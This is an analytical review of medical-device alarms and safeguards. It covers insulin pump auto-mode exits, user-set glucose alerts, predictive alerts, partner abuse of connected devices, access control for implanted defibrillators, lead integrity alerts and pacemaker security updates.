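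### Fewer exits with the MiniMed 780G

Medtronic's successor to the 670G, the MiniMed 780G, still hands control back, but much less often. In the main trial of its new algorithm, users had 1.3 exits from automatic mode a week and started 29% of them, according to MDedge. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who had 0.9 exits a week and spent 94.1% of their time in automatic mode. The system started about one exit every two and a half weeks (0.4 a week).

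These real-world figures date from 2022 and may not fit current pumps. FDA's *MiniMed 780G System* describes an updated algorithm that changes how automatic corrections are calculated and how the system adapts from day to day, and that works only with newer sensors. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, one of those sensors, the Guardian 4, needs no finger-prick calibration, which removes one cause of exits. However, the 4,120 users were still doing an average of 3.4 finger-pricks a day, so the drop in exits did not depend on ending them.

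A change in what regulators considered safe also helped. Bailey, an investigator quoted in The Hospitalist, says that regulators first saw forced exits as a safety feature because they regarded standard care as safe. They later recognised that hybrid closed-loop systems were generally safer than managing insulin without them, and allowed the new system to have fewer rules. For many people, a forced exit meant switching to manual control, which was riskier.

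It is harder to tell whether fewer handovers improved people's glucose or mainly spared them interruptions. The FLAIR trial compared the new algorithm with the 670G in 113 people aged 14 to 29. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that with the new algorithm they had fewer alerts and spent more time with their glucose in range and a similar amount of time with it low. But the new algorithm also gave automatic correction boluses and let users choose a lower glucose target, and either change could raise time in range even if the number of handovers stayed the same.

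In Berget's study, people who spent more time in Auto Mode had lower glycated haemoglobin. This could be partly because high glucose forces exits from Auto Mode, so people whose glucose is already well controlled find it easier to stay in it.

Berget's figures allow a rough guess. Time between 70 and 180 mg/dl rose by 6.2 percentage points, from 50.7% to 56.9%, in a group using Auto Mode about half the time. If Auto Mode caused the whole gain, using it all the time would add about 12 points, and raising use from 51% to the 780G's 94% would add about 5. This assumes that the people who gave up would have benefited as much as those who continued. Fewer exits could well improve glucose even with an unchanged algorithm, but a convincing test would have to give two groups the same algorithm with different exit rules. It would also need far more than FLAIR's 113 participants to show whether relaxing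 the rules increases the number of severe lows or cases of ketoacidosis.

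## Letting patients set their own alerts

An alert protects a patient only if she leaves it on and acts on it, so Venugopalan and colleagues let users of GlucOS, their experimental insulin system, choose when its low-glucose alert sounds and how often it repeats. They call users the system's last line of defence, after the software's limits on dosing. Six people tried the alert and spent less time with low glucose. This is modest evidence that an early warning helps, but much weaker evidence that letting users choose the settings adds to the benefit.

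### How the GlucOS alert works

The software finds the straight line that best fits the last 20 minutes of sensor readings and extends it by 15 minutes. If the line crosses the user's chosen threshold within those 15 minutes, her phone shows an alert.

Suppose five readings, taken five minutes apart, are 111, 104, 100, 94 and 91 mg/dl. The best-fitting line falls by 1 mg/dl a minute and is now at 90, so it will reach 75 in 15 minutes. A user who set her threshold at 80 gets an alert now, while one who set it at 70 gets an alert five to ten minutes later if her glucose keeps falling at the same rate.

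The line doesn't account for food or insulin. If she ate a biscuit five minutes ago, the alert may be unnecessary, and if she has just taken a large dose, it may come late. Venugopalan and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a calculation simple enough to check. Users said in interviews that knowing how the prediction worked helped them trust it, and that this made managing diabetes less of a mental burden.

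The six users were university students with type 1 diabetes who tried the alert for two months in the summer of 2024. They did not use GlucOS to dose insulin, and they kept the ordinary alarms on their glucose monitors. They could set the threshold and how often the alert repeated while their glucose stayed low. Five changed these settings, and the sixth said the defaults were already suitable. The group's average time below 70 mg/dl fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or from about 39 minutes a day to 23. It fell for every participant, and all six kept using the alert after the study.

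An earlier version of the software was designed to balance safety against annoyance automatically. Venugopalan and colleagues replaced this with user settings because participants wanted to be able to adjust the alert themselves.

At first, a separate app produced the predictive alerts, which kept the alert code away from the code that controls insulin. The app got its glucose data over the internet, so the alerts stopped when one participant lost their connection while canoeing. This was a bad time to lose them because exercise makes insulin act more strongly. Apple's phone software did not let the app and GlucOS exchange data directly in the way the researchers needed, so they moved the alerts into the core GlucOS program on the phone. The alerts now work offline, but the program that controls the pump contains more code that could go wrong.

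### What six students can show

The study had no control group, so extra attention to glucose could account for some or all of the improvement. People often watch their glucose more closely when they join a study, and these students also filled in weekly surveys and met the researchers every month. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the alert did nothing and each student's time with low glucose was equally likely to rise or fall, it would fall for all six about 1.6% of the time.

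Venugopalan and colleagues point out that the drop of 1.1 percentage points is larger than the 0.9 points in a leading trial of automated insulin delivery. The comparison is not very informative, because the leading trial was randomised and lasted six months, while theirs was a before-and-after study of six people.

The case for personal settings is weaker still. Everyone could change the alert, so nobody knows how the same students would have done with the defaults. Five of them wanted different settings, but a person can prefer a quieter alarm that makes them less safe. The researchers would also have stopped the study if a participant had spent 8% or more of a week below 70 mg/dl, or more than 1% below 54 mg/dl. This limited the harm from a badly chosen setting, and ordinary users do not have that protection.

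Nobody attacked the students' devices, so the study measured the alert's effect on ordinary lows. The alert should also help after a malicious overdose, but it may not prompt the user to eat enough. Suppose an attacker makes the pump deliver 5 extra units to someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dl per unit. That insulin could lower her glucose by 200 mg/dl, and if 10 g of carbohydrate raises it by 40 mg/dl, she needs about 50 g. An alert that warns only of a coming low gives her no reason to eat more than the usual 15 g. If she eats only that much, she stays low, and how soon the alert repeats could matter a great deal.

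If an attacker withholds insulin instead, her glucose rises and the low-glucose alert never sounds.

### Do higher alarm thresholds prevent lows?

Lin, Groat and colleagues (2019), in *Alarm Settings of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems and Associations to Glucose Outcomes*, compared the settings and glucose records of 95 people at one American university clinic. None of them had a pump that adjusted or suspended insulin automatically. The average threshold for the low alarm was 73 mg/dl, so the researchers divided the group there:

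| Over two weeks | Low alarm set below 73 mg/dl | Low alarm set at 73 mg/dl or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dl | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Time below 54 mg/dl | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dl | 67.6% | 57.3% |
| Average glucose | 153 mg/dl | 175 mg/dl |

People who set a higher threshold for their low-glucose alarm spent half as much time low. They also had much higher glucose overall, so the result is hard to interpret. The earlier alarm may have prompted them to eat in time. But people who aim for lower glucose will have more lows anyway, and they may lower the threshold because those lows keep setting off the alarm.

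Raising a person's threshold should produce more low alarms, as Giza and colleagues note, but the two groups had about the same number. Perhaps people adjust the threshold until the alarm goes off about as often as they can bear, or perhaps those with a high threshold learn to keep their glucose higher so that the alarm stays quiet. Lin and colleagues recorded everyone's settings only once, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

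They also looked for the best threshold and arrived at 75 mg/dl for people who want to spend less than 1% of their time low. It separates people only weakly. About 64% of those who met that target had their alarm at 75 or higher, but so did about 40% of those who missed it. (The paper labels its second rate a false positive rate of 60%, but its own summary index works only if 60% is the share correctly excluded.)

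The other setting that GlucOS users controlled was whether the alarm repeated. A third of them had repeats switched on, which made no detectable difference to the time they spent with low glucose. People who had switched off the low alarm also did not differ clearly from those who used it, but there were only nine of them, and their monitors still had a fixed alarm at 55 mg/dl.

A Czech systematic review, *High-rank technology in the medicine* (2021), found few studies of specific alarm settings and no agreed guidance on how to choose them. In those studies, alarm thresholds above 4.0 mmol/l (72 mg/dl) were associated with fewer and shorter episodes of low glucose.

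Studies that follow the same people through a change give somewhat better evidence. In one, described by Healio (2023), people moved from the FreeStyle Libre 1 sensor to the Libre 2, which has low-glucose alarms that each user can set. After 12 weeks they spent less time below 70 mg/dl. But they gained alarms and personal settings at the same time, and the study had no control group. Half of the participants had a threshold of 70 or lower, so many may have done just as well with an alarm fixed at 70.

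*The Effect of Do-It-Yourself Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring on Glycemic Variables* reports a randomised trial in which participants began with three recommended alerts and could adapt them as they liked. The researchers could not measure how often they did, and the trial could not isolate the effect of personal settings because any benefit could have come from the monitor, the recommended alerts or the changes.

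### Warnings that come before the low

The evidence for predictive alerts is better, though still limited. The largest study comes from Dexcom, whose G6 monitor introduced an alert called Urgent Low Soon. The alert sounds when the software predicts a reading of 55 mg/dl or below within 20 minutes. The monitor then holds back the ordinary low alarm for half an hour to limit alarms.

Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance with a Continuous Glucose Monitoring System's Predictive Low Glucose*, compared 1,424 people's readings in the 30 days before and after they moved to the G6 from an older model without the alert. Time below 70 mg/dl fell from 3.7% to 3.0% among those whose ordinary low alarm was set at 70, and from 2.3% to 2.0% among those with it set at 80. These reductions, about ten and four minutes a day, are smaller than the 16 minutes among the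 GlucOS students. Time below 54 mg/dl fell proportionally more, from 1.0% to 0.6% in the first group and from 0.6% to 0.4% in the second.

An alert aimed at serious lows would be expected to produce that pattern. But time above 250 mg/dl also fell, from 12.6% to 11.1% among those with the alarm at 70, which a low-glucose alert could not directly cause. Puhr and colleagues suggest that people had fewer serious lows and so overate less afterwards. Or something else may have changed, such as people's interest in a new device. All the researchers worked for Dexcom, and they excluded anyone who had switched the new alert off.

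The study also excluded anyone who changed their low-alarm threshold while taking part. The results therefore apply to one predictive alert that used the same rule for everyone, and don't show whether adjusting that alert helps.

A small randomised trial reported in Drug Topics (2024) better isolates the effect of prediction. Twenty adolescents spent two weeks with an alarm that sounded when their glucose reached 70 mg/dl and two weeks with one that sounded 20 minutes before it was expected to reach that level. Half started with each alarm, and all had a two-week break before switching. They spent less time with low glucose when using the predictive alarm. Because each adolescent tried both alarms at the same threshold, the result cannot be explained by differences in settings or between cautious and careless people. Two weeks is too short to show whether they would still respond to the alarm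 after several months.

Ordinary alarms probably help as well. Puhr and colleagues cite an experiment by Davey and colleagues in which an alert at 80 mg/dl reduced the number of lows by 44%, compared with monitoring with the alerts disabled. This is some experimental support for having an alarm and for making it earlier, but the studies of personal settings provide no comparable evidence.

### People who no longer feel their lows

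People with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia may be the least able to choose a good alarm setting. A person who feels shaky at 65 mg/dl soon learns that an alarm at 60 is too late, but someone who feels nothing at 50 has no symptoms to show that the setting is too low.

Wearing a monitor does not remove the difference between these groups. Lin, Groat and colleagues (2020), in *Associations Between the Time in Hypoglycemia and Hypoglycemia Awareness Status*, studied 99 people who wore a monitor nearly all the time. The 49 with impaired awareness still spent more time below 70 and below 54 mg/dl than the 50 with normal awareness. Frequent lows may have caused some of the impaired awareness, since they can dull the symptoms.

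Monitors can still help this group a lot. Dexcom's *HypoDE Study* summarises a randomised trial of 158 adults with impaired awareness or a history of severe lows, in which monitoring reduced low-glucose events by 72%. According to Puhr and colleagues, clinicians in that trial set each participant's alert thresholds individually. The trial tested the whole monitor, so it does not show how much the individual thresholds contributed, but it suggests that clinicians and patients could choose them together.

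*High-rank technology in the medicine* suggests that people with impaired awareness might temporarily raise the low alarm to as much as 6 mmol/l, or 108 mg/dl. That would be hard to live with for long, because an automated system aiming for 110 mg/dl would keep its wearer close to the alarm threshold even when working perfectly. For these people a predictive alert looks more practical, since it can give them time to act without sounding whenever glucose is in the lower part of the normal range.

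### Should everyone have the same alert?

Uniform alerts have advantages. If every monitor sounds at 70 mg/dl, a teacher or a grandparent knows what the sound means. The manufacturer can test one setting thoroughly. Nobody can turn the alarm down after an irritating week and forget to turn it up again, and an attacker who gets into the app has fewer settings to change.

The usual argument for letting patients set their own alerts is that people switch off an alarm that annoys them, or stop wearing the device. In the studies of young people that Giza and colleagues reviewed, between 12% and 62% of users had stopped using their diabetes technology, and in one study half of the former users blamed too many alarms. Adolescents also described being embarrassed when an alarm went off at school. Some people with persistently high glucose take each alarm as a reminder that they are failing, and if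 a uniform alert leads them to take off the sensor, they will get no alerts.

People do accept some uniform alerts. More than 97% of G6 users kept Urgent Low Soon switched on, although Dexcom had fixed its threshold and timing. It sounded less than once a day on average and warned of seriously low glucose. This suggests that people mind a uniform alert much less when it is rare and important, and that personal settings matter more for alarms that sound often.

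In the 2019 study by Lin and colleagues, people who had set their high-glucose alarm at 205 mg/dl or below got about 31 high alarms in two weeks, compared with 14 for those who had set it higher. The group with the lower setting also had lower average glucose, so the extra alarms may have been worth having. Yet people who got more high alarms took somewhat longer to come back down from a high. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but glucose that stays high also sets off more alarms. The study found no such link for low alarms.

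*Situational Awareness and Proactive Engagement Predict Higher Time in Range*, a study of adolescents and young adults using automated insulin delivery, has the same difficulty. Participants spent less time in the target glucose range on days when they received more alerts, and more time in range on days when they acknowledged a larger share of them. Poor glucose control itself triggers alerts, so the first finding does not show that alerts make control worse. The second is more encouraging, although people who are coping well that day may have more time to look at their phones.

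Clinicians do not agree on the best advice either. Giza and colleagues write that some recommend extreme thresholds to avoid nuisance alarms, while others recommend a fairly high threshold for lows so that patients catch more of them.

### When someone else controls the settings

Other people can also misuse a patient's personal settings. In *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things*, Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar (2026) examine the danger from partners, relatives and carers, who need no technical skill if they know the patient's password, own her account or can pick up her phone. They cite a British media report of someone assaulting their partner by remotely giving an overdose through a connected insulin pump.

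Straw and colleagues also describe a hypothetical abuser who causes low glucose while making the sensor records look normal, so that the victim begins to doubt her symptoms. They did not estimate how often such abuse happens or study alert settings. Still, anyone who could open the app to give a dose could probably lower the alert threshold first, or make the alert repeat less often.

Locking the settings would prevent only that part of the attack. The abuser could still give the insulin, and the patient could no longer adjust her own alarm. Straw and colleagues explain that many controllers for medical devices have no password because it might delay life-saving care. Parents of young children and carers of adults who cannot manage a device also need the same access that an abuser would exploit.

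It seems better to let people change the settings but make it hard to weaken an alert secretly. The pump could display a notice on its own screen for a day after anyone lowers the threshold, and keep a record that the app cannot erase. The record would help only if someone looked at it. When Straw and colleagues asked police and forensic practitioners to investigate a staged death by insulin overdose, participants routinely overlooked the medical devices.

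Emergency contacts are a harder problem. Sending unanswered alarms to a partner makes sense for most patients, because the partner can wake them or bring sugar. But if the partner gave the overdose, the alarm only confirms to them that the overdose is working. Patients should be able to choose their contacts privately, and clinicians should ask about contacts when the partner is out of the room.

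### A fixed alarm beneath the personal ones

Manufacturers have already combined alerts that patients can control with alerts that they cannot turn off. As of 2020, according to *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, people with a Dexcom or Medtronic monitor could turn off every alert except an urgent one at 55 mg/dl. The Eversense monitor had a low glucose alert that users could not turn off, but they could choose its threshold. Newer products may have different limits.

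The arrangement is sensible because it lets people reduce the alarms that bother them most and keeps one for emergencies. But Puhr and colleagues write that symptoms of too little glucose in the brain, which include confusion, commonly appear at 55 mg/dl or below. If a patient has turned off every other alarm, the one at 55 may sound when she is already too confused to deal with it. If her glucose is falling by 1 mg/dl a minute, an alarm at 70 would sound 15 minutes earlier.

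An alarm at 55 mg/dl is also less accurate than one at a higher threshold. *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults* gives these figures for sensors worn on the arm:

| Alert threshold | Alerts that were correct | True lows that the alert detected |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mg/dl | 51.0% | 75.8% |
| 70 mg/dl | 86.9% | 88.8% |
| 90 mg/dl | 92.2% | 96.1% |

The urgent alarm is better than the 51% figure makes it look. Half of the alerts at 55 mg/dl were wrong by the study's stricter test, but true glucose was below 70 for 91% of them, so the wearer usually needed to eat. It is more worrying that the alarm missed a quarter of serious lows. A fixed alarm at 70 would miss fewer, but the study counted more than three times as many alerts at that threshold, and people would find it much harder to tolerate.

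A predictive alarm would be a better fixed minimum than a threshold alarm. Dexcom's Urgent Low Soon alarm warns of the same 55 mg/dl level but can sound up to 20 minutes earlier, and nearly everyone in Dexcom's data tolerated it. However, G6 users could switch it off, and only the later alarm at 55 mg/dl was compulsory. Making the predictive alarm compulsory would give most people more time to act with little extra annoyance. The threshold alarm should stay on too, in case the prediction fails.

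None of these fixed alarms covers high glucose. In the 2019 study by Lin and colleagues, 12 of the 95 people had switched off their high alarm. Someone who does that and then loses her insulin supply, through a blocked tube or an attack, may get no glucose warning before she feels ill. Sensors are accurate enough for a compulsory high alarm. In the G7 study, 90% of alerts at 300 mg/dl were correct for sensors on the arm, and true glucose was above 250 for nearly all of the alerts. But the alarm would sound too often for some people, who reach 300 on most days. An alarm that sounded only after two hours above 300 might be rare enough to keep and still leave time to prevent ketoacidosis.

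Making an alarm impossible for patients to turn off also doesn't guarantee that they will hear it. The phone may silence it, and patients can still take off the sensor, as many did when they gave up on the MiniMed 670G.

### Software that chooses the settings

Software can use far more data to set an alert threshold than a patient can when choosing between 70 and 80 mg/dl. It fitted the context-aware monitors' thresholds to each patient, but those thresholds only had to suit her body. An alert threshold also has to suit her patience, her job and her sleep, and she has more information about those than the software has.

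A program could try to learn this from her behaviour, for example by delaying alerts that she usually ignores, but it is hard to tell why she ignores them. If she does not respond to five 3 a.m. alarms in one week, she may have decided that they are useless, or she may have slept through them. If she is asleep, the alarm should get louder. A program that treats every unanswered alarm as a sign of annoyance would make it quieter for the person in most danger.

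Her later readings would help show whether she needed the alarm. If her glucose recovered by itself within a few minutes, the alarm was probably unnecessary, but if it stayed at 52 for an hour, she needed the alarm and did not hear it. A well-designed program would learn only from alarms whose outcome it could check, and would never adjust the fixed minimum. It would also have to account for other people using the device, since an abusive partner could train it to stop alerting her by repeatedly dismissing alerts.

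Simple rules can remove some unnecessary alarms without any learning. Giza and colleagues describe work by Scheinker and colleagues in which alarms for people who aim for a tighter glucose range would sound 22% to 41% more often than ordinary ones. Requiring three readings in a row on each side of the threshold offset some of this increase. With readings every five minutes, the rule delays an alarm by about ten minutes. The delay hardly matters when glucose is rising slowly, but if it is falling by 2 mg/dl a minute, the patient's glucose will fall another 20 mg/dl before the alarm sounds.

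### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial would give everyone the same sensor, prediction method and fixed urgent alarm, and vary only how the other alert settings are chosen. One group would keep the manufacturer's defaults, another would choose their own settings, and a third would use settings chosen by software.

A fourth group should get settings copied from people who chose their own. Without it, the result would be ambiguous. Suppose people who choose their own settings mostly raise the threshold from 70 to 80 and then have fewer lows. They might benefit from having an alarm that suits them, or simply from an earlier alarm, which the manufacturer could give to everyone. The fourth group would have the same mix of thresholds, but not matched to the person. If they did worse than people who chose their own, the choice itself would matter, but if they did just as well,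 a better default would be enough.

The software should record every change to the settings, which the do-it-yourself trial could not do. Besides measuring time below 54 mg/dl, the researchers should count unanswered alarms, nights of broken sleep and people who stop wearing the sensor. They should follow participants for at least six months, since people may tire of an alarm as slowly as many tired of the 670G. They should also recruit enough people with impaired awareness to analyse separately, since their results could well differ.

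Such a trial would need to be large. In Puhr's data, time below 70 mg/dl varied between people with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 565 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point, or seven minutes a day. Adjusting for each person's glucose before the trial could reduce that number considerably, but six would still be far too few.

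The trial could also use test alarms to measure how people might respond to an attack. With participants' consent, the app could sound a few unannounced alarms over the six months, some at night, and record how long each person took to confirm that they were awake. A personal setting that reduced ordinary lows but made people slower to answer those alarms would be a poor security measure.

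## Implanted defibrillators and brain stimulators: when the patient cannot take over

A person whose insulin pump fails can inject insulin with a pen, and one whose glucose is falling can eat sugar. Patients with an implanted defibrillator or brain stimulator carry no comparable remedy. An alarm may still save them, but usually by getting them to someone who can repair, reprogram or replace the device.

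An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small generator under the skin of the chest, with a wire, called a lead, that runs into the heart. It monitors the heart's electrical signal for dangerously fast rhythms. In the worst of these, ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and will usually die within minutes unless a shock restores her heartbeat. The ICD gives that shock automatically. If it fails, she depends on someone nearby to start chest compressions and find an external defibrillator.

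A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through thin wires into the brain, most often to reduce the tremor, stiffness and slow movement of Parkinson's disease. Many patients have a controller for adjusting the settings at home, as Straw and colleagues describe. The controller cannot restore stimulation if the generator's battery is flat or a wire has broken, and the patient's oral medication may replace only part of the lost effect.

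### Blocking commands, stopping shocks or carrying on

Clinic staff adjust an ICD by radio, using equipment called a programmer. *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin and colleagues, 2008) showed that one model also accepted commands from home-made equipment, which could change its settings or make it deliver a large shock. The risk to patients was low because that model's radio worked only at short range. But *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) reports that some newer implants can communicate from up to five metres away.

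An implant that rejected every unfamiliar programmer would stop such an attack, but it would also reject one used by an emergency doctor. If a patient needs urgent surgery far from home, staff have to turn off her ICD's shocks first, or it may shock her during the operation. On many models they can suspend shocks without a programmer by holding a magnet over her chest, but a magnet does not let them change the other settings.

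Turning off the shocks from an implanted defibrillator (ICD) is safe only while the patient's heart rhythm stays normal. When an insulin pump stops, the patient's glucose rises, but a patient whose ICD is off feels well until she needs it. Vollmann, Zabel and Francis (2008) explain in *Patient Alerting Features in Implantable Defibrillators* that some ICDs therefore alert the patient if someone has mistakenly left fibrillation detection, or three or more of the treatments for it, switched off. The same alert would help if someone had switched them off on purpose. Restarting the shocks on a timer, as insulin pumps restart basal delivery after two hours, would be risky because, if they were turned off for an operation, it might not be over.

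Continuing therapy can also do harm. An ICD may misread a harmless fast heartbeat or electrical noise from a damaged lead and give a shock the patient doesn't need, known as an inappropriate shock. *A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* describes an extreme example and cites an estimate that about 18% of ICD patients have at least one inappropriate shock over five years. It also cites a hazard ratio for death of 3.7 among people with five or more. The shocks may not have caused all of the increased risk, since people with worse heart disease may also be more likely to have them.

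### Warning the patient or blocking the stranger

Halperin and colleagues proposed that an implant should make a sound or vibrate when it communicates by radio. Their prototype ran on energy from the incoming signal, so an attacker could not use it to drain the implant's battery. Such a warning never locks out a doctor. A patient who notices it can move away or ask for help, and the noise might deter an attacker.

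In *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (2008), Denning, Fu and Kohno found the audible warning insufficient, although Fu and Kohno had helped to develop it. The sound cannot block a command, and the patient may be incapacitated shortly after she hears it. After an insulin overdose she would often have time to eat, but fibrillation would leave her only seconds to act. The warning would be more useful against a command that turned off her defibrillator's shocks, because a clinic could check the settings before her next dangerous heart rhythm.

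Their alternative is a wristband called a Cloaker. The wristband and the implant share a secret key and exchange short coded messages. While the messages keep arriving, the implant accepts only programmers that the wristband has approved, including the one at her own clinic. In an emergency, a doctor takes off the wristband, the messages stop, and the implant accepts any programmer. The same happens if the wristband breaks or its battery runs out, which engineers call failing open. A pulse sensor helps the wristband detect whether she is wearing it, so that it doesn't lock doctors out when it is in a coat pocket.

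The interval between messages is a compromise between quick access and battery life. If messages come every ten seconds, a doctor waits about ten seconds for access, but the implant's radio uses more power, and replacing the battery requires surgery. Messages every five minutes would save power, but the doctor might have to wait five minutes.

An attacker might also exploit failing open by interfering with the messages, so that the implant responds as though the wristband were gone. Denning and colleagues suggest sending the messages at unpredictable times and having the wristband alert the patient to interference, since she may be able to move away. They tested the idea only in a software simulation. The wristband would not protect a patient who left it at home, or whose partner took it off while she slept in order to harm her. It might also remind her of her illness all day.

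A reader that works only when held against the patient's skin would require less of her. Denning, Fu and Kohno object that attackers are often good at extending the range of short-range radio, and that someone could hide equipment where patients pass close by. Healthcare in Europe describes a later design that uses small, deliberate movements of a hub worn by the patient as a code, so that she is aware of each attempt to gain access. It is meant for implants powered from outside the body. Any design that relies on the patient's awareness needs a separate means of access for emergencies, because she may be unconscious.

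### What patients and clinicians thought of the designs

For the 2010 interviews, Denning and colleagues showed mock-ups of eight designs to 13 patients aged 41 to 80 from a Boston clinic. Nine had pacemakers, which keep the heart from beating too slowly, and four had ICDs. The patients' ratings come from the 11 whose answers the researchers could classify. Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, later presented six designs to 24 people who worked in or around medicine, most of them doctors and nurses.

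| Design | Patients: liked / disliked (of 11) | Medical group: liked / disliked (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband that also warns of magnets and calls emergency services | 5 / 3 | 14 / 4 |
| Plain wristband | 0 / 4 | Not shown |
| Reader held against the body | 3 / 0 | 9 / 6 |
| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 / 2 | 9 / 10 |
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 0 / 3 | 7 / 11 |
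| Password tattoo visible under ultraviolet light | 2 / 3 | 4 / 13 |

Both wristbands offered the same protection against attackers, but none of the patients liked the plain one. Five liked the version that could also call for help in a cardiac emergency, a feature that mattered more to them than security. The medical group saw only the version with the extra features, so their approval is partly due to those. They also liked it because it guaranteed emergency access. Some of the group worried that patients would have no incentive to wear it or that it would call emergency services needlessly.

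The two groups had different objections to an implant that opens access when it detects an emergency. The medical group doubted that it could recognise one, and one participant wrote that "current devices can't even recognize some arrhythmias correctly". Some patients disliked that the implant would change its access rules without telling them.

A sound or vibration would solve the patients' problem, but patients also complained about alarms. One thought a sudden alarm would be very distressing, and an alarm in a crowd would need explaining to strangers. It seems sensible to keep loud alarms for problems that need immediate action and to use a gentle vibration for a change in access, so that a patient who didn't expect the change could ask about it.

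No single design suited everyone. A choice between the reader and the wristband with emergency features would have given 7 of the 11 patients something they liked, and adding the ultraviolet tattoo would have raised that to 9. But a choice of systems could slow down emergency staff, who would first have to find out which one the patient had. Denning and colleagues warn that delays can directly affect safety.

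Ten of the 12 patients who gave a clear answer were unconcerned that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, but seven of nine agreed that future implants should have more protection. The sample is small, and views may have changed since 2010, but the answers suggest that patients will often not use protection they must charge, wear and remember.

### Warnings that a lead is failing

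Lead alerts provide much better evidence than the security proposals because thousands of people have lived with them. A damaged lead can produce electrical noise that the ICD counts as heartbeats. If it counts enough, it shocks a patient whose heart is beating normally. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead was particularly prone to fracture, and in 2008 the company released the Lead Integrity Alert, software that could be loaded into ICDs already in patients.

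When this software detects signs of a fracture, it sounds an alert and makes the ICD count 30 fast beats out of 40, rather than, say, 18 out of 24, before it classifies the rhythm as fibrillation. At 240 beats a minute, 18 beats take 4.5 seconds and 30 take 7.5. A patient with real fibrillation therefore waits about three seconds longer for treatment, but a short burst of noise is more likely to end before it causes a shock. This compromise between switching the ICD off and leaving it unchanged works even if the patient does not hear the alert.

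At one American centre that followed 461 of these leads, 52 failed. Inappropriate shocks were the first sign of failure in 18 of 26 patients without the software and 4 of 23 with it. Patients who had such shocks received an average of 13 without the software and 3 with it. The comparison was not randomised. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, a small retrospective study of patients with failed leads, similarly found inappropriate shocks in 3 of 35 patients whose ICD had a lead-alert function and 16 of 59 whose ICD did not.

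The warning often comes early enough to be useful. The trade magazine DAIC reports that the software gave at least three days' notice of unnecessary shocks in 76% of patients. The other 24% had less notice, so Medtronic has good reason to advise anyone who hears the tone to seek immediate medical attention.

Many patients do not notice or recognise the tone. At the American centre, 8 of 25 patients whose alert sounded did not immediately hear it or know what it was, although staff had demonstrated the tone to patients and their families. In the Medtronic ICDs that Vollmann and colleagues describe, the tone sounds once a day at a set time. Some patients miss it, and others mistake a noise in the room for it and report "phantom alerts" that the clinic cannot confirm. Makers have tried vibration and a separate device with a warning light. These may be easier to notice, but the patient still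 has to contact a doctor before anyone can fix the problem.

Lead alerts are so rare that patients have little chance to become familiar with them. Poole, Swerdlow and colleagues, in *Clinical performance of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead monitoring diagnostics* (2022), followed 4,942 patients for an average of 19 months and recorded 124 alerts, or about one for every 64 years of living with an ICD. An ICD patient is unlikely to tire of her alarm, as someone might whose glucose monitor sounds every day, but she may have forgotten what it means by the time it sounds. A short test tone at each check-up would help her remember.

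The alerts detected all 48 lead failures in that study (95% confidence interval for sensitivity 92.6% to 100%), but only 13.6% of leads that had moved or pierced the heart. Among 34 failures in the part of the lead that senses the heartbeat, an alert based on noise detected 33, while one based on an electrical resistance limit detected 9. Vollmann and colleagues had explained that a daily resistance test can miss a fracture because the broken ends may at first separate only for a moment, for instance when the patient moves her arm.

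Only 39% of the alerts came from lead failures. A glucose alarm with that record would be hard to live with, but a clinic can examine the ICD's recordings before anyone operates. No patient whose alert was unrelated to the lead system had a lead replaced unnecessarily. Some false alerts about the lead also reveal a real danger. *Lead Integrity Alert Triggered by T-wave Oversensing* (Aboud and Clair, 2020) describes a 76-year-old man with an intact lead whose ICD was counting the electrical recovery after each heartbeat as another beat, an error that can itself cause inappropriate shocks.

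Knowing about a possible fault seems to trouble patients less than inappropriate shocks do. According to *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, patients whose recalled lead had caused no problems functioned as well psychologically as patients with other leads, whereas inappropriate shocks can profoundly affect wellbeing. This is some reassurance about telling patients of a risk, but it does not measure how frightening patients find an alarm from inside their chest.

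### Telling patients about a security flaw

Unlike an alert, which sounds when something has happened to one patient's device, a security flaw notice goes to everyone who has the model, usually before anyone has been harmed. Each patient then has to weigh the risk of a possible attack against the risk of the fix.

In August 2017, the FDA announced new firmware (built-in software) for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. The update corrected flaws that could have let someone nearby change the pacing or drain the battery. Nobody had reported such an attack on a patient. The update required a clinic visit and took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a fallback mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute.

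Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% risk that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely. That is about one in 33,000, or about 14 failures if all 465,000 patients had the update. For a patient who considered a failed update and a serious cyberattack equally harmful, updating made sense if she thought her chance of such an attack over the pacemaker's remaining life was above one in 33,000. Nobody could tell her what that chance was. A failed update would be less harmful than an attack, though, because it would happen in the clinic, where staff could help. The FDA suggested that patients who depended on every paced beat have the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and a new pacemaker.

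An update that requires a visit can take a long time to reach patients, even when the benefit is clear. Swerdlow, who studied the Lead Integrity Alert, said staff could load it painlessly in one minute during a standard check. Yet a year after its release, 30% of patients with remote monitoring had not received it, according to a news item from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A security update without a visible benefit could easily take even longer.

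Someone with a pacemaker cannot do much at home about a flaw in its firmware, but users of insulin pumps have had more options. In 2016, Animas warned that someone nearby might be able to trigger a dose through the wireless remote of its OneTouch Ping pump. It suggested that users stop using the remote, limit the size of doses, or turn on a vibration that would alert them to a remote dose.

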